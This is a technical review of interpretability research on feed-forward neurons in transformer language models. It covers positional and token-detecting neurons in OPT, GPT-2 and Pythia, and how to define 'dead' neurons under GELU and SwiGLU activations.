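Voita and colleagues trained two 125M models to find out where positional neurons come from, one with position vectors and one without. They followed OPT's setup but used OpenWebText, a corpus of 3 billion tokens, and trained each model for 300,000 batches. The model without position vectors still developed many strong positional neurons. None were oscillatory, and they showed broader patterns, such as firing only before or only after a certain position.

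Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) had already shown, in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, that models without position vectors learn position. They trained classifiers to predict a token's position from each layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model of this kind. The predictions were no better than chance at the first layer, but improved within four layers, and by the middle of the network they were about as accurate as those for a model with learned position vectors. Leaving out position vectors raised the model's perplexity only from 13.05 to 13.10.

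Haviv and colleagues suggest that the positional information comes from the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. They tested this with a model that attends in both directions and so has no causal mask. Its perplexity was 147 without position encodings and about 4 in the versions that had them.

The mask can convey position. If an attention head spreads its weight evenly over all available tokens, the first token gets a weight of 1/p at position p, so anything unique to that token arrives with a strength that depends on position. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) cites a 2023 proof that a single attention layer without position encodings can recover positions perfectly.

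This signal is precise only near the start. It drops by 9% from position 10 to position 11, but by just 0.1% from position 1,000 to 1,001. Haviv and colleagues likewise found that their classifiers' predictions were sharper at the beginning of a text than later on.

The shape of the signal may also explain the missing oscillatory neurons. A ReLU neuron fires when its input exceeds a threshold. A signal that only falls can cross that threshold only once, so the neuron fires either only before or only after a certain position. Learned position vectors can vary along the text in any way that reduces the loss, so a neuron that receives them as input can switch on and off many times.

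Positional neurons can explain only part of how models without position vectors encode position, though Voita and colleagues present them as the mechanism. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, so their neurons can respond to position only after attention has written it into the residual stream. The neurons may then sharpen the signal or make it easier for later layers to use.

Whether oscillatory neurons appear also depends on training length. Voita and colleagues examined their model that uses position vectors after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. It had very strong positional patterns each time, but oscillatory neurons only at 300,000. The model without position vectors might therefore also have developed some with more training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* measured much smaller gradients towards positional patterns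 in such models at the start of training, which is some reason to think they learn these patterns more slowly.

Oscillatory neurons appear late in training, which also complicates the comparison between model sizes. OPT's 66B model used batches four times as large as the 125M model's, so if both processed the same amount of text, the 66B model took only a quarter as many training steps. Its lack of oscillatory neurons could partly reflect this difference. Larger models often learn more per step, which may weaken this explanation, but the published experiments do not rule it out.

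### Models with other position schemes

Like OPT, GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, and later work confirmed that it has positional neurons. Most later models don't learn position vectors. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 2 use rotary position encoding (RoPE) in every attention layer. RoPE rotates the vectors that attention compares, which makes the attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, and it adds no position vector to the residual stream.

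A neuron in a rotary model therefore depends on attention for any information about absolute position, as in the 125M model that had no position vectors. That model is a better guide to Llama or Qwen here than OPT itself. If rotary models resemble it, they could have neurons that switch at a certain position but would probably lack oscillatory ones. The rotary variant that Dong and colleagues studied does form distinct position vectors, which could provide the input that position-switching neurons need.

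Some recent models may provide much less of the information about absolute position that a neuron would need to fire only after position 1,000, for example. These models combine global attention layers, which cover the whole text, with local layers, and leave position encodings out of the global ones. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, name Kimi K3 as an example. They cite earlier work in which classifiers could recover absolute position from models that used only global attention without position encodings, but not from models that alternated it with sliding-window attention, where each token attends only to the most recent ones. Their experiments indicate that such mixed models encode relative position instead, because local layers make the vectors of nearby tokens more similar.

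Dong and colleagues found distinct position vectors in a model with sliding windows in every layer, and each layer added 512 distinct positions, the size of the window. But they counted a vector as distinct if its cosine similarity to a reference vector was below 0.99. A difference that small may be visible in an average over thousands of texts but too faint for a neuron to detect in a single text.

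Enouen and Galhotra provide a more controlled comparison, using three 665-million-parameter models. Two of them alternate sliding-window and global attention, and differ in whether the global layers use RoPE. The model with RoPE in those layers looked up an item by its place in a list in 19.4% of test cases, compared with 10.0% for the model without it. Place in a list differs from token position, but the result shows that the position scheme alone can change how much a model relies on order. If a SwiGLU model has few positional neurons, its position scheme is therefore as plausible a cause as its activation function.

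### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Positional neurons are also relevant to a popular account of feed-forward layers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) describe each neuron as a key-value pair. The key is the neuron's input weights, which match a pattern in the text, and the value is its output vector, which raises the probability of tokens likely to follow that pattern. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer ReLU model and showed annotators the 25 passages that most activated each one. The annotators found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron.

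Voita and colleagues object that a strong positional neuron fits neither half of this description. It fires at the same positions regardless of the text, and its output vector does not seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens.

The objection to the first half is well supported. Geva and colleagues were also unlikely to notice such neurons. They split their training texts into sentences, so their inputs were too short to show a neuron switching at position 1,000. They also asked annotators to look only for textual patterns. A pattern had to appear in only 3 of the 25 passages to count, which could happen by chance even for a neuron that ignores content.

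The objection to the second half is weaker, because Voita and colleagues report no measurements for it and many ordinary neurons in early layers would fail the same test. Geva and colleagues checked whether the token that each neuron's output vector promotes most is the one that follows the neuron's strongest trigger. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose to only 3.5% in higher layers, though that is far above chance. They suggest that early layers may represent information in a different form from the one the final prediction uses. If so, a projection onto the vocabulary would miss it.

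The arithmetic of the key-value account, a weighted sum of output vectors, still holds, and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes feed-forward layers this way. But the claim that every key matches a textual pattern has to change. The ten oscillatory neurons in OPT-125M make up only 0.3% of their layer, so they are better seen as exceptions to the account than as a refutation of it.

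## Deciding when a neuron is off if its output is never exactly zero

All the OPT tests start from the same record of whether a neuron's output was non-zero on each token. Voita and colleagues call this distinction trivial under ReLU.

If any nonzero output counts as firing, almost every neuron in a GELU or SwiGLU model fires on almost every token. Repeating the study with this rule would find almost no dead, n-gram-detecting or positional neurons, whatever the model had learned. Almost no neuron would stay off throughout, a handful of tokens could hardly ever account for 95% of a neuron's firings, and position can't help predict whether a neuron fires if it always does. Li and colleagues chose ReLU models partly because GELU would have required them to set a threshold.

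### Five replacements for exact zero

If a ReLU neuron's pre-activation is negative on every token, its activation is always zero. It then adds nothing to the residual stream, its output never varies, and removing it changes nothing. Under a smooth function these properties come apart, and each suggests a different criterion for when a neuron is off:

- its pre-activation is negative
- its activation is smaller in size than some threshold
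- the vector it adds to the residual stream is shorter than some threshold
- its output hardly varies from token to token, so a fixed bias vector could replace it
- removing it hardly changes the model's output

Calling a neuron off when its pre-activation is zero or negative requires no tuned threshold, and it marks exactly the tokens where a ReLU neuron with the same pre-activations would be off. But zero is not a natural boundary for GELU, which Hendrycks and Gimpel designed to weight inputs by their value instead of gating them by sign. GELU's output passes smoothly through zero, so it changes little between pre-activations of −0.1 and 0.1.

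A threshold on the activation has a different problem, which is worst in gated neurons. Doubling a SwiGLU neuron's input weights and halving its output vector doubles the activation, which may then cross the threshold even though the neuron still adds the same vector to the residual stream. Testing for exact zero avoids this problem because rescaling leaves zero unchanged.

The length of the added vector, |a| × ‖v‖, doesn't depend on such rescaling. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *ReLU² Wins*, measured it in LLaMA-2 7B, a SwiGLU model, and found that on a given token most neurons add very short vectors and a few add long ones. To decide which vectors were short enough to ignore, they summed all the vectors shorter than a candidate threshold and divided the length of that sum by the length of the layer's whole output. They used the highest threshold that kept this ratio under a chosen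 limit.

Summing matters because small contributions can accumulate. Ten thousand vectors of length 0.1 add up to a length of about 10 if their directions are random, but to 1,000 if they all point the same way. In LLaMA-2, leaving out the weakest 70% of neurons gave a ratio of about 0.2 and lowered average benchmark performance by about 1%. That 70% is an average over tokens, not a count of dead neurons, because a neuron that is among the weakest on one token may be among the strongest on the next.

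How much a neuron's activation varies is a better guide to how much information it passes on. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) measures one neuron's influence on a later neuron by the variance of its contribution to the later neuron's pre-activation. This variance depends on how much the first neuron's activation varies after normalisation, and on the dot product between its output vector and the later neuron's input weights. Most of these dot products are close to zero, so a neuron can have almost no influence on most later neurons and still influence a few.

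Removing a neuron seems the most direct way to test whether it is off, but the result depends on where one measures the effect. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) defines a neuron's impact as the change in the model's final output when the neuron is switched off. To save computation, it measures the change in the output of the neuron's own layer instead. Since a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over its neurons, this is equivalent to measuring the vector the neuron adds. Only the effect on the final output reflects later layers, which may amplify or cancel that vector.

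### Three neurons that never switch on

Three hypothetical neurons show how much the criteria's results differ. The first is a GELU neuron whose pre-activation is −1.2, −1.0 or −0.8. The second is a GELU neuron whose pre-activation is −6.2, −6.0 or −5.8. The third is a SwiGLU neuron whose gate reading is −3.2, −3.0 or −2.8 and whose input reading is always 20. Each neuron takes its three values equally often. The GELU neurons' output vectors have length 2, and the SwiGLU neuron's has length 1. All thresholds in the table are 0.2, and the variation is the standard deviation of the contribution.

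| Criterion | GELU near −1 | GELU near −6 | SwiGLU, gate near −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of pre-activation or gate reading | negative: dead | negative: dead | negative: dead |
| Average size of activation | 0.155: dead | below 0.0000001: dead | 2.85: alive |
| Average size of contribution | 0.31: alive | below 0.0000001: dead | 2.85: alive |
| Variation of contribution | 0.026: dead | below 0.0000001: dead | 0.29: alive |
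| Change in layer output after removal | 0.31: alive | below 0.0000001: dead | 2.85: alive |

The neuron near −6 is dead under every criterion, but the neuron near −1 is harder to classify. It sits close to the lowest point of the GELU curve, where changes in the pre-activation barely affect the output, so it subtracts nearly the same vector on every token and gives later layers almost no information about the text. Setting its output to zero would shift the residual stream by 0.31 on every token, but replacing it with its average would leave a typical error of only 0.026.

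The SwiGLU neuron is also nearly constant relative to its own average, which accounts for 99% of its mean squared output, about the same share as for the GELU neuron near −1. But replacing the SwiGLU neuron with its average would still leave an error of 0.29, almost as large as that GELU neuron's entire contribution. Anyone using a variance criterion therefore also has to choose whether to compare a neuron's variation with its own average or with the rest of the layer.

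That result depends on the input reading staying at 20. If it alternated between 20 and −20, the outputs would average about zero and a bias could not replace any of them. But even a constant neuron may be useful. Gerstner and Schütze mention that some gated models, such as OLMo, have no bias terms, and a neuron that always adds the same vector could serve as one.

These figures don't measure how much worse the model's predictions would get. A vector of length 2.85 may be large or negligible, depending on the size of the residual stream and on what later layers read from it.

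### Two readings and four sign combinations

A gated neuron's two readings can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. For readings of size 3 and 20, the activations are:

| Gate reading | Input reading | SwiGLU activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 57.15 |
| 3 | −20 | −57.15 |
| −3 | 20 | −2.85 |
| −3 | −20 | 2.85 |

The sign of the activation does not indicate whether a neuron is off, because it can be positive or negative whether the gate is open (a positive reading) or closed (a negative reading). The sign is also partly a matter of convention. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing the signs of both the input weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, because the activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign.

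The sign of the gate reading doesn't have this ambiguity, but it separates strong from weak outputs better when the gate reading is further from zero. For the same input reading, a SwiGLU neuron's activation is e^g times as large in magnitude at a gate reading of g as at −g. That ratio is about 20 at g = 3, but only 2.7 at g = 1.

The gate is not enough on its own either, because an input reading near zero turns the neuron off even when the gate is open, and a large reading can make the neuron active even when the gate is nearly closed. In the worked example, the SwiGLU neuron's gate value after SiLU is about −0.14, which is smaller in magnitude than the activation of the GELU neuron with a pre-activation near −1, yet the SwiGLU neuron's full activation is 18 times as large. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues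 (2025) therefore test the gate value, the input reading and their product separately, keeping only the largest entries of each.

A closed gate also reverses the neuron's response to its input reading. When the gate reading is −3, raising the input reading from 20 to 21 lowers the activation by 0.14, whereas the same change would raise the activation if the gate were open. If a neuron's gate is usually closed, someone examining its weights can therefore infer the opposite of what it typically does. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) give this as a reason for reporting their ungated models first in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*.

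In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that separates the four cases. They ran OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens from 45,734 texts, counted how often each case occurred for every neuron, and stored the 16 strongest examples of each. Neuron 9,634 in the last layer has weights related to the word "again". When both readings are negative, its largest activations often fall on tokens such as "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, and the neuron makes that word more likely. These activations are much smaller than the neuron's largest overall, so a list of only its strongest activations would have missed them.

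Gerstner and Schütze (2025) described the same behaviour as a negative activation multiplying a vector that points away from "again". *GLUScope* describes it as a positive activation multiplying a vector that points towards "again". The two descriptions are equivalent but give the activation opposite signs, so results based on the sign of a gated activation are hard to compare between papers.

### Published criteria for neurons that are nearly dead

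Dufort-Labbé and colleagues define a dead neuron as one that becomes inactive during training and stays that way, where inactive means zero output on the entire training set. This is stricter than requiring zero output on a test corpus, but it still requires exact zeros. Their paper mostly uses ReLU.

One way to relax the definition is to replace "zero" with "small". *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) suggests extending its ReLU theory to functions such as Swish by counting "weak" data points, where the gradient is small, instead of dead ones. It argues that the two are probably equivalent in practice, because training averages gradients over many examples and the weak ones add little. The equivalence is less certain for a neuron with only weak data points, because it has no strong gradients to outweigh the small ones, and an optimiser such as AdamW may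 scale up small gradients.

Lillo and Cheney (2025), in *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning*, count a neuron with a smooth activation function, such as GELU or Swish, as effectively dead if it is stuck on a flat part of the curve or if its output is negligible relative to the rest of its layer. In a separate test, they call a neuron saturated when the absolute slope of its activation function is below 0.001. GELU neurons are saturated at pre-activations below about −3.8, and SiLU neurons only below about −9. Of the three neurons in the worked example, only the one near −6 would count as saturated.

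By their first criterion, about 45% of neurons were inactive when the average slope for negative inputs approached zero, and networks with more inactive neurons tended to be less accurate. These were small convolutional networks learning a sequence of image classes, so the percentage can't be used to estimate how many neurons are inactive in language models. The study does show that dead neurons can be counted in networks with smooth activation functions once "dead" is defined.

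The choice of range can also change the result considerably. Lillo and Cheney compare activation functions by the share of a typical pre-activation range where the slope is below 0.001, and give −100 to 100 as an example of such a range. On that range, the share is 50% for ReLU, about 48% for GELU and about 45% for SiLU. From −6 to 6, the same calculation gives 50%, 18% and essentially 0%.

For gated layers, *Aurora* (2026) instead defines a dead component by what happens in training, namely persistently low gradients and small weight updates.

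### Is GELU in practice a ReLU?

Much interpretability research avoids the problem by treating a neuron as off when its pre-activation is negative. Gerstner and Schütze quote earlier researchers calling GELU "essentially the same activation as a ReLU". This approximation seems fair because GELU's negative outputs are all small, while its positive outputs have no upper limit, and because Li and colleagues found that pre-activations tend strongly to be negative with GELU too.

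*Bug or Feature²* (2026) provides more direct evidence from three networks, including the image models ResNet and MaxViT-Tiny. With GELU, 58% to 71% of the pre-activations were negative, but at most 8% of the outputs counted as zero. After the networks were switched to ReLU and trained for one more epoch, 58% to 74% of the pre-activations were negative, and accuracy had fallen by at most one percentage point. The paper concludes that GELU had already pushed these neurons' outputs close to zero and that ReLU only made them exactly zero. The extra epoch weakens this conclusion because the networks could have adjusted their weights to compensate for the missing negative outputs.

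The "again" neuron is a counterexample because it does something interpretable while its gate is closed. Gerstner and Schütze believe it is the first known case in which negative values of Swish play a crucial role. Their evidence is weights and example texts, which show what the neuron writes but not how much the prediction depends on it.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examines a small group of neurons whose pre-activations deviate strongly from a bell curve. In its example from OPT-1.3B, the pre-activations have one main peak below zero and a tail of positive values, so their sign separates the usual state from the unusual one fairly well. In a comparable neuron from Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, most values lie around zero and several other peaks are negative. A sign test would split the values around zero and treat all the negative peaks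 as the same state. Setting only the negative pre-activations of about 1% of neurons to zero also damaged grammar in three SwiGLU models.

These findings are compatible, since most negative outputs may be dispensable while those of a small minority of neurons are not. The sign is therefore a reasonable first approximation for describing a whole layer, but weak evidence that any particular neuron is inactive.

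### Which OPT tests carry over

The token test only needs a way to divide tokens into two groups, and the sign of the pre-activation or gate reading can do this. The 95% rules then work as before, but the counts may still not be comparable with those from ReLU models. Suppose a GELU neuron's pre-activation is 3 on "weather" and fluctuates between −0.2 and 0.2 on all other tokens. The neuron clearly singles out "weather", but it fails the test because its pre-activation is often positive on other tokens. A ReLU neuron with the same pre-activations would fail too, but if GELU neurons generally have pre-activations closer to zero, as Kong and colleagues' example might suggest, more of them would fail for this reason. Repeating the test with a higher cut-off would show whether this affects the counts.

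In a gated model, the test can also miss detectors that rely on their input reading. A neuron's gate might open on every noun while its input reading is far from zero only on "weather". The neuron would look like a general noun neuron from the gate's sign, although it contributes only on that word.

The positional test carries over in the same way. Reducing a pre-activation to its sign can only lose information about position, so the sign never scores higher than the full value and the test may miss some positional neurons. The neurons it finds do change sign with position, but a change from −0.01 to 0.01 would hardly affect the output, so the size of the change in activation would also need checking. Measuring the share of variance that position explains doesn't require deciding when a neuron is off.

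The count of dead neurons transfers least well to GELU and SwiGLU models. In the worked example, one to three of the three neurons count as dead, depending on the criterion, and lowering the activation threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 would reclassify one of them as active. Using the same threshold for every layer could also make a model look misleadingly similar to OPT, whose dead neurons are all in the first half of the network. Zhang and colleagues found that neurons in LLaMA-2's later layers add longer vectors on average. A single threshold would therefore tend to classify more early neurons as dead, even if they were as important to their own layers as later neurons are to theirs.

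## Activation counts in GELU models: GPT-2 and Pythia

Nobody seems to have repeated the whole OPT study on a GELU model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They mainly studied whether models trained from different random initial weights develop the same neurons, but they also looked for token detectors and positional neurons in GPT-2, partly with the methods of Voita and colleagues.

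### Matching neurons across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different random seed, and repeated the experiments on Pythia-160M. They ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large mixed corpus, through the models. They correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the other four. A correlation near 1 means that the activations of two neurons rise and fall on the same tokens.

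Neurons can also correlate for an uninteresting reason. If a whole layer carries some piece of information, almost any combination of its neurons will partly track it. To correct for this, they also mixed the neurons of each layer at random and looked for the best match among the mixtures. A neuron's excess correlation is

(1/4) × Σ [ best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a random mixture ],

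where the sum runs over the other four models. A neuron with an average best match of 0.9, against 0.3 for the mixtures, has an excess correlation of 0.6. They call a neuron universal if the value is above 0.5, though they say there is no principled place to draw the line.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27%) counted as universal, although the paper's comparison between models gives 1.23%. That comparison also gives 1.26% for Pythia-160M and 4.16% for GPT-2 small. One explanation in the paper is that larger models have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 small, so size can't explain the gap between those two. They do differ in training data, position encoding and dropout.

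Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed the five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens. The universal share was 4.74% a quarter of the way through, 5.56% at the halfway point and 5.71% at three quarters. They judged each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16%. Most of the matching neurons were there early, and over 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next.

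These percentages measure how many neurons are universal, not how many are dead neurons, token detectors or positional neurons. A neuron that detects "weather" in only one of the five copies is not universal, even if it detects the word cleanly. Universal neurons are therefore a sample in which to look for familiar types, and the sample probably favours interpretable neurons.

### Labelling neurons by variance

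To sort the universal neurons into types, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test divides all tokens into two groups, for example those that contain a digit and those that don't. If a share β of the tokens has the property, a neuron's score is

1 − [ (1 − β) × V₀ + β × V₁ ] / V,

where V is the variance of the neuron's activation over all tokens, V₁ its variance over tokens with the property and V₀ its variance over the rest. The score is 1 if the activation is constant within each group and 0 if the property tells us nothing about it.

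Unlike the OPT 95% rule, this test doesn't require deciding when a GELU neuron is off. It also measures something different, which the table illustrates with four hypothetical "weather" detectors. Each has a pre-activation of 3 on "weather", and a positive pre-activation counts as firing under the OPT rule.

| Pre-activation on other tokens | Share of tokens that are "weather" | OPT 95% rule | Variance explained |
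|---|---|---|---|
| evenly spread from −0.2 to 0.2 | 1 in 10,000 | fails | 21% |
| evenly spread from −0.2 to 0.2 | 1 in 1,000 | fails | 73% |
| evenly spread from −3.2 to −2.8 | 1 in 10,000 | passes | 99.8% |
| as in the previous row, but 0.5 on 1 token in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | fails | 88% |

The neuron in the last row has ten times as many weak firings as strong ones. The OPT rule weights all these firings equally and rejects the neuron. The variance test gives large activations more weight, which seems fairer because they change the residual stream more.

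The variance test has its own limitations. The first two neurons behave identically, but their scores differ by a factor of more than three because the word is rarer in one case. Small fluctuations on thousands of other tokens can outweigh a strong response to a rare one. The test is also symmetric, so a neuron that is active on everything except "weather" would score as highly as a "weather" detector. Gurnee and colleagues don't state the minimum score for including a neuron in a family, so even a complete list of their families could not be compared with the 5,351 token detectors in OPT-66B.

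### Token, previous-token and position neurons

The most common type Gurnee and colleagues found is the unigram neuron, their name for a token detector. These neurons occur mostly in the first two layers. Some distinguish between variants of a word, such as "on" as a whole word and "on" inside a longer one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model uses unigram neurons to add information about a token that its embedding cannot hold. Each neuron in one subgroup responds most strongly to a particular letter on its own and less strongly to tokens that begin with that letter. They found universal neurons of this kind for 18 of the 26 letters.

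Many unigram neurons have near duplicates that respond to the same token. This is odd if neurons are scarce, because one neuron with a longer output vector could do the work of two. The paper lists several possible reasons, including:

- weight decay, which makes it cheaper to spread a job over several neurons
- leftovers from earlier in training that no longer do anything useful
- averaging, where several imperfect detectors together make fewer errors
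- hidden differences, where neurons share a common trigger but respond to different rare ones

Very few of the pairs have nearly identical weights, which Gurnee and colleagues take as evidence for averaging or hidden differences. In OPT, each layer mostly detects tokens that no earlier layer detects. The two findings are compatible because duplicates can occur in the same layer.

They also reran the token tests with every label shifted by one position and found neurons that depend only on the previous token, for example on whether it contains a comma. Most are in layers 4 to 6, counting from zero. These neurons show that attention has passed on the previous token's identity by that depth, but they are not yet n-gram detectors because they ignore the current token. The study has no test for two- or three-token sequences like the one for OPT.

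To find positional neurons, Gurnee and colleagues followed the OPT procedure and computed the mutual information between a neuron's activation and the token's position in the text. They found neurons with a variety of positional patterns, concentrated in layers 0 to 2. GPT-2 learns a vector for every position, as OPT does, so this is a fairly clean test of the activation function, and it shows that positional neurons do not need ReLU. It is less clear why GPT-2 has them, because, as the paper points out, the position vectors could have supplied the same output directly.

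Early layers contain more than token and position detectors. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) identified first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small that respond to the surrounding text, including one that separates British and Commonwealth spelling from American. Gibson found them using the model's weights and a single sample text, with the current token fixed at "the". Gibson set the cut-off to select at least 100 neurons, so the number is not an estimate of how many exist. Because such neurons exist, a first-layer neuron without an obvious trigger token may have another function and not be idle.

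### Why a GELU detector looks like a ReLU detector at rest

Compared with other neurons in their layers, universal neurons have large weights and a large negative bias, so their average pre-activation is well below zero and they fire less often. Their pre-activations are also heavily skewed, mostly negative but occasionally very positive. For the other neurons, Gurnee and colleagues usually found a distribution close to a bell curve.

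Suppose a universal neuron rests at a pre-activation of −3 and rises to 3 on its trigger. GELU turns these values into −0.004 and 2.996, so the output at rest is about 1/740 the size of the output on the trigger. A ReLU neuron with the same pre-activations would output 0 and 3, so for most purposes the two neurons are the same.

The resemblance depends on how far below zero the neuron's pre-activation usually is. If it is usually near −1, the neuron would be one of those that steadily subtract a small amount from the residual stream. The published comparison ranks neurons within their layers and gives no typical pre-activation for universal neurons, so we cannot tell how many are as inactive as the example.

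The way the neurons were selected may also explain part of the profile. A few very large activations can dominate a correlation, so two neurons that spike on the same rare token will correlate strongly. A random mixture of thousands of neurons is unlikely to reproduce such spikes, so the baseline stays low and the excess correlation is high. Neurons that share a smoother signal with much of their layer would score lower, even if they recur in every copy. The profile is therefore good evidence that ReLU-like detectors exist in GELU models, but weaker evidence that universal neurons in general behave this way.

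Nandan and colleagues set all universal neurons in GPT-2 small to zero and found a large change in its predictions, especially when they did this in the first layer. They also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons changed the predictions very little. That would be remarkable, since those are about 94% of the total, and the result needs replication before anyone concludes that GPT-2 hardly uses them.

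### Neurons that fire constantly and subtract what they read

Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the neurons whose activations are very often positive have input weights and output vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions, with cosine similarities down to about −0.8. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, and few are universal. The researchers list this result among their unexplained findings.

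Such a neuron removes part of what it detects. Suppose its input weights and output vector both have length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.8. If the activation is 2, the neuron's output lowers the residual stream's component along the input weights by 1.6. When the pre-activation is nearly always well above zero, where GELU is close to a straight line, the neuron removes roughly the same fraction of that component on nearly every token.

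These neurons resemble the OPT detectors that suppress their own trigger: both sit early in the network, and their output opposes what they respond to. However, the OPT detectors fire on only a handful of tokens, while these neurons fire on most tokens. Gerstner and Schütze, who call neurons with opposed input and output weights depletion neurons, caution that the OPT analysis did not compare input weights with output vectors, so its detectors may or may not belong to this type.

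Gurnee and colleagues found another kind of suppression in GPT-2's last layers, where many neurons lower the probability of a coherent set of tokens, such as years. These neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set, perhaps because the model is reducing its confidence in a plausible but uncertain prediction. They concern the next token, not the current one, so they are not a counterpart to the "weather" neuron in OPT.

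### N-gram neurons in Pythia

The best evidence on n-grams comes from an earlier study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), in which Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. They looked for neurons that fire on the compound but not on word pairs that share just one of its words.

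For each compound, they found many single neurons that separated it almost perfectly from those pairs. But on a much wider range of text, the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated sequences. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". When the researchers searched 10 billion tokens for its strongest activations, 16 of the top 20 were on a fragment of German words beginning "Schönhe", so someone who saw only those examples would have taken it for a German neuron.

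The model can still recognise a particular compound by combining several such neurons. Suppose three neurons each fire with strength 1 on a thousand different word pairs, and no two of them share any pair except "social security". Their sum is 3 on that pair and at most 1 on any other. This works well for n-grams because only one sequence of a given length can end at each token, so two different pairs never trigger the neurons at the same token. In Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues found that the sum of three neurons separated "social security" from all other pairs nearly perfectly.

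They also found signs of this arrangement in the weights. Neurons in the early layers combine large input weights with large negative biases, as their idealised model of such codes predicts. The bias keeps a neuron's activation low when only part of a pattern is present. For example, if the bias is −3 and each of two words contributes 2, one word gives a pre-activation of −1 and both give 1. ReLU would output exactly 0 for the single word, whereas GELU outputs −0.16 for the single word and 0.84 for the pair.

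These neurons would fail the OPT test for trigram detectors, which allows at most 50 different trigrams per neuron. This doesn't show that clean n-gram detectors are rarer under GELU. The OPT study counted the neurons that passed its test but did not describe those that failed, and many of those may look like Pythia's. The 2023 study searched for neurons that respond to chosen compounds and never counted the neurons that respond to only a few sequences. The effect of model size is also hard to compare. In OPT, the number of trigram detectors jumps at 30 billion parameters, far beyond the largest of these Pythia models. In Pythia, the number of neurons needed to identify a compound hardly changed up to 6.9 billion parameters.

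*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B that responds to several forms of "for example", including "e.g.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple".

*Fluent dreaming for language models* searched for text that maximizes the neuron's activation, and activations above 5 almost always came from phrases of this kind. The neuron responds to a meaning more than to a fixed sequence of tokens, so a test based on exact trigrams could easily miss it.

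Automatic labelling has not established how common such neurons are. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote explanations for GPT-2's neurons, and the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* notes that the scores are lower in deeper layers, which is consistent with early layers having simpler neurons. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the GPT-2 XL explanations with the most confident scores.

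### Position neurons in Pythia

All the position neurons that Gurnee and colleagues show come from GPT-2 small, and there seems to be no published count for Pythia. Pythia has no position vectors, and its attention and feed-forward layers work in parallel, so its first feed-forward layer receives only the current token's embedding. Neurons in that layer therefore cannot respond to position or to a preceding word. In GPT-2, however, the first layer is one of the three where position neurons are concentrated.

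Later layers of Pythia receive information about position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes a way to estimate it by averaging the residual stream at each position over 32 sequences, each made of a start marker and 127 random tokens. Because the tokens are random, the average mainly reflects what depends on position. The method works on Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, measured halfway through the network.

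This is a property of the whole stream, and any single neuron may not follow it. The sequences are also too short to reveal a neuron that switches at position 1,000. Running the mutual-information test on Pythia's second and later layers would be a simple way to check whether positional neurons still occur with rotary encoding.

### The missing count of dead neurons

Gurnee and colleagues recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron had a positive activation, but they do not report how many neurons never fire. A share of exactly zero over 100 million tokens would be a stricter result than the one for OPT, since it would rule out firing rates above about 3 in 100 million.

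In the published rankings, universal neurons typically rank low in firing frequency within their layers, even though they fire on some tokens. If 70% of a layer never fired, as in parts of OPT-66B, any neuron that fired at all would rank above the 70th percentile. Such layers are therefore probably uncommon in these GELU models, at least where universal neurons occur. But the models have only hundreds of millions of parameters, and small OPT models also have fewer dead neurons, so GELU may not be the reason.

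The only direct figure seems to come from a company blog post, Neptune's *Detecting and Fixing 'Dead Neurons' in Foundation Models* (2025), which reports that about 0.1% of the neurons in a six-layer version of GPT-2 were dead. The post counts a neuron as firing when its output exceeds 0.001, and as dead when it fires on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. A working detector for a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens could therefore count as dead. The threshold also appears to apply to the output's absolute value, in which case a GELU neuron counts as off only when its pre-activation is below about −3.4 or almost exactly zero. The figure is weak evidence because it comes from one tiny model and a small sample of Wikipedia text.

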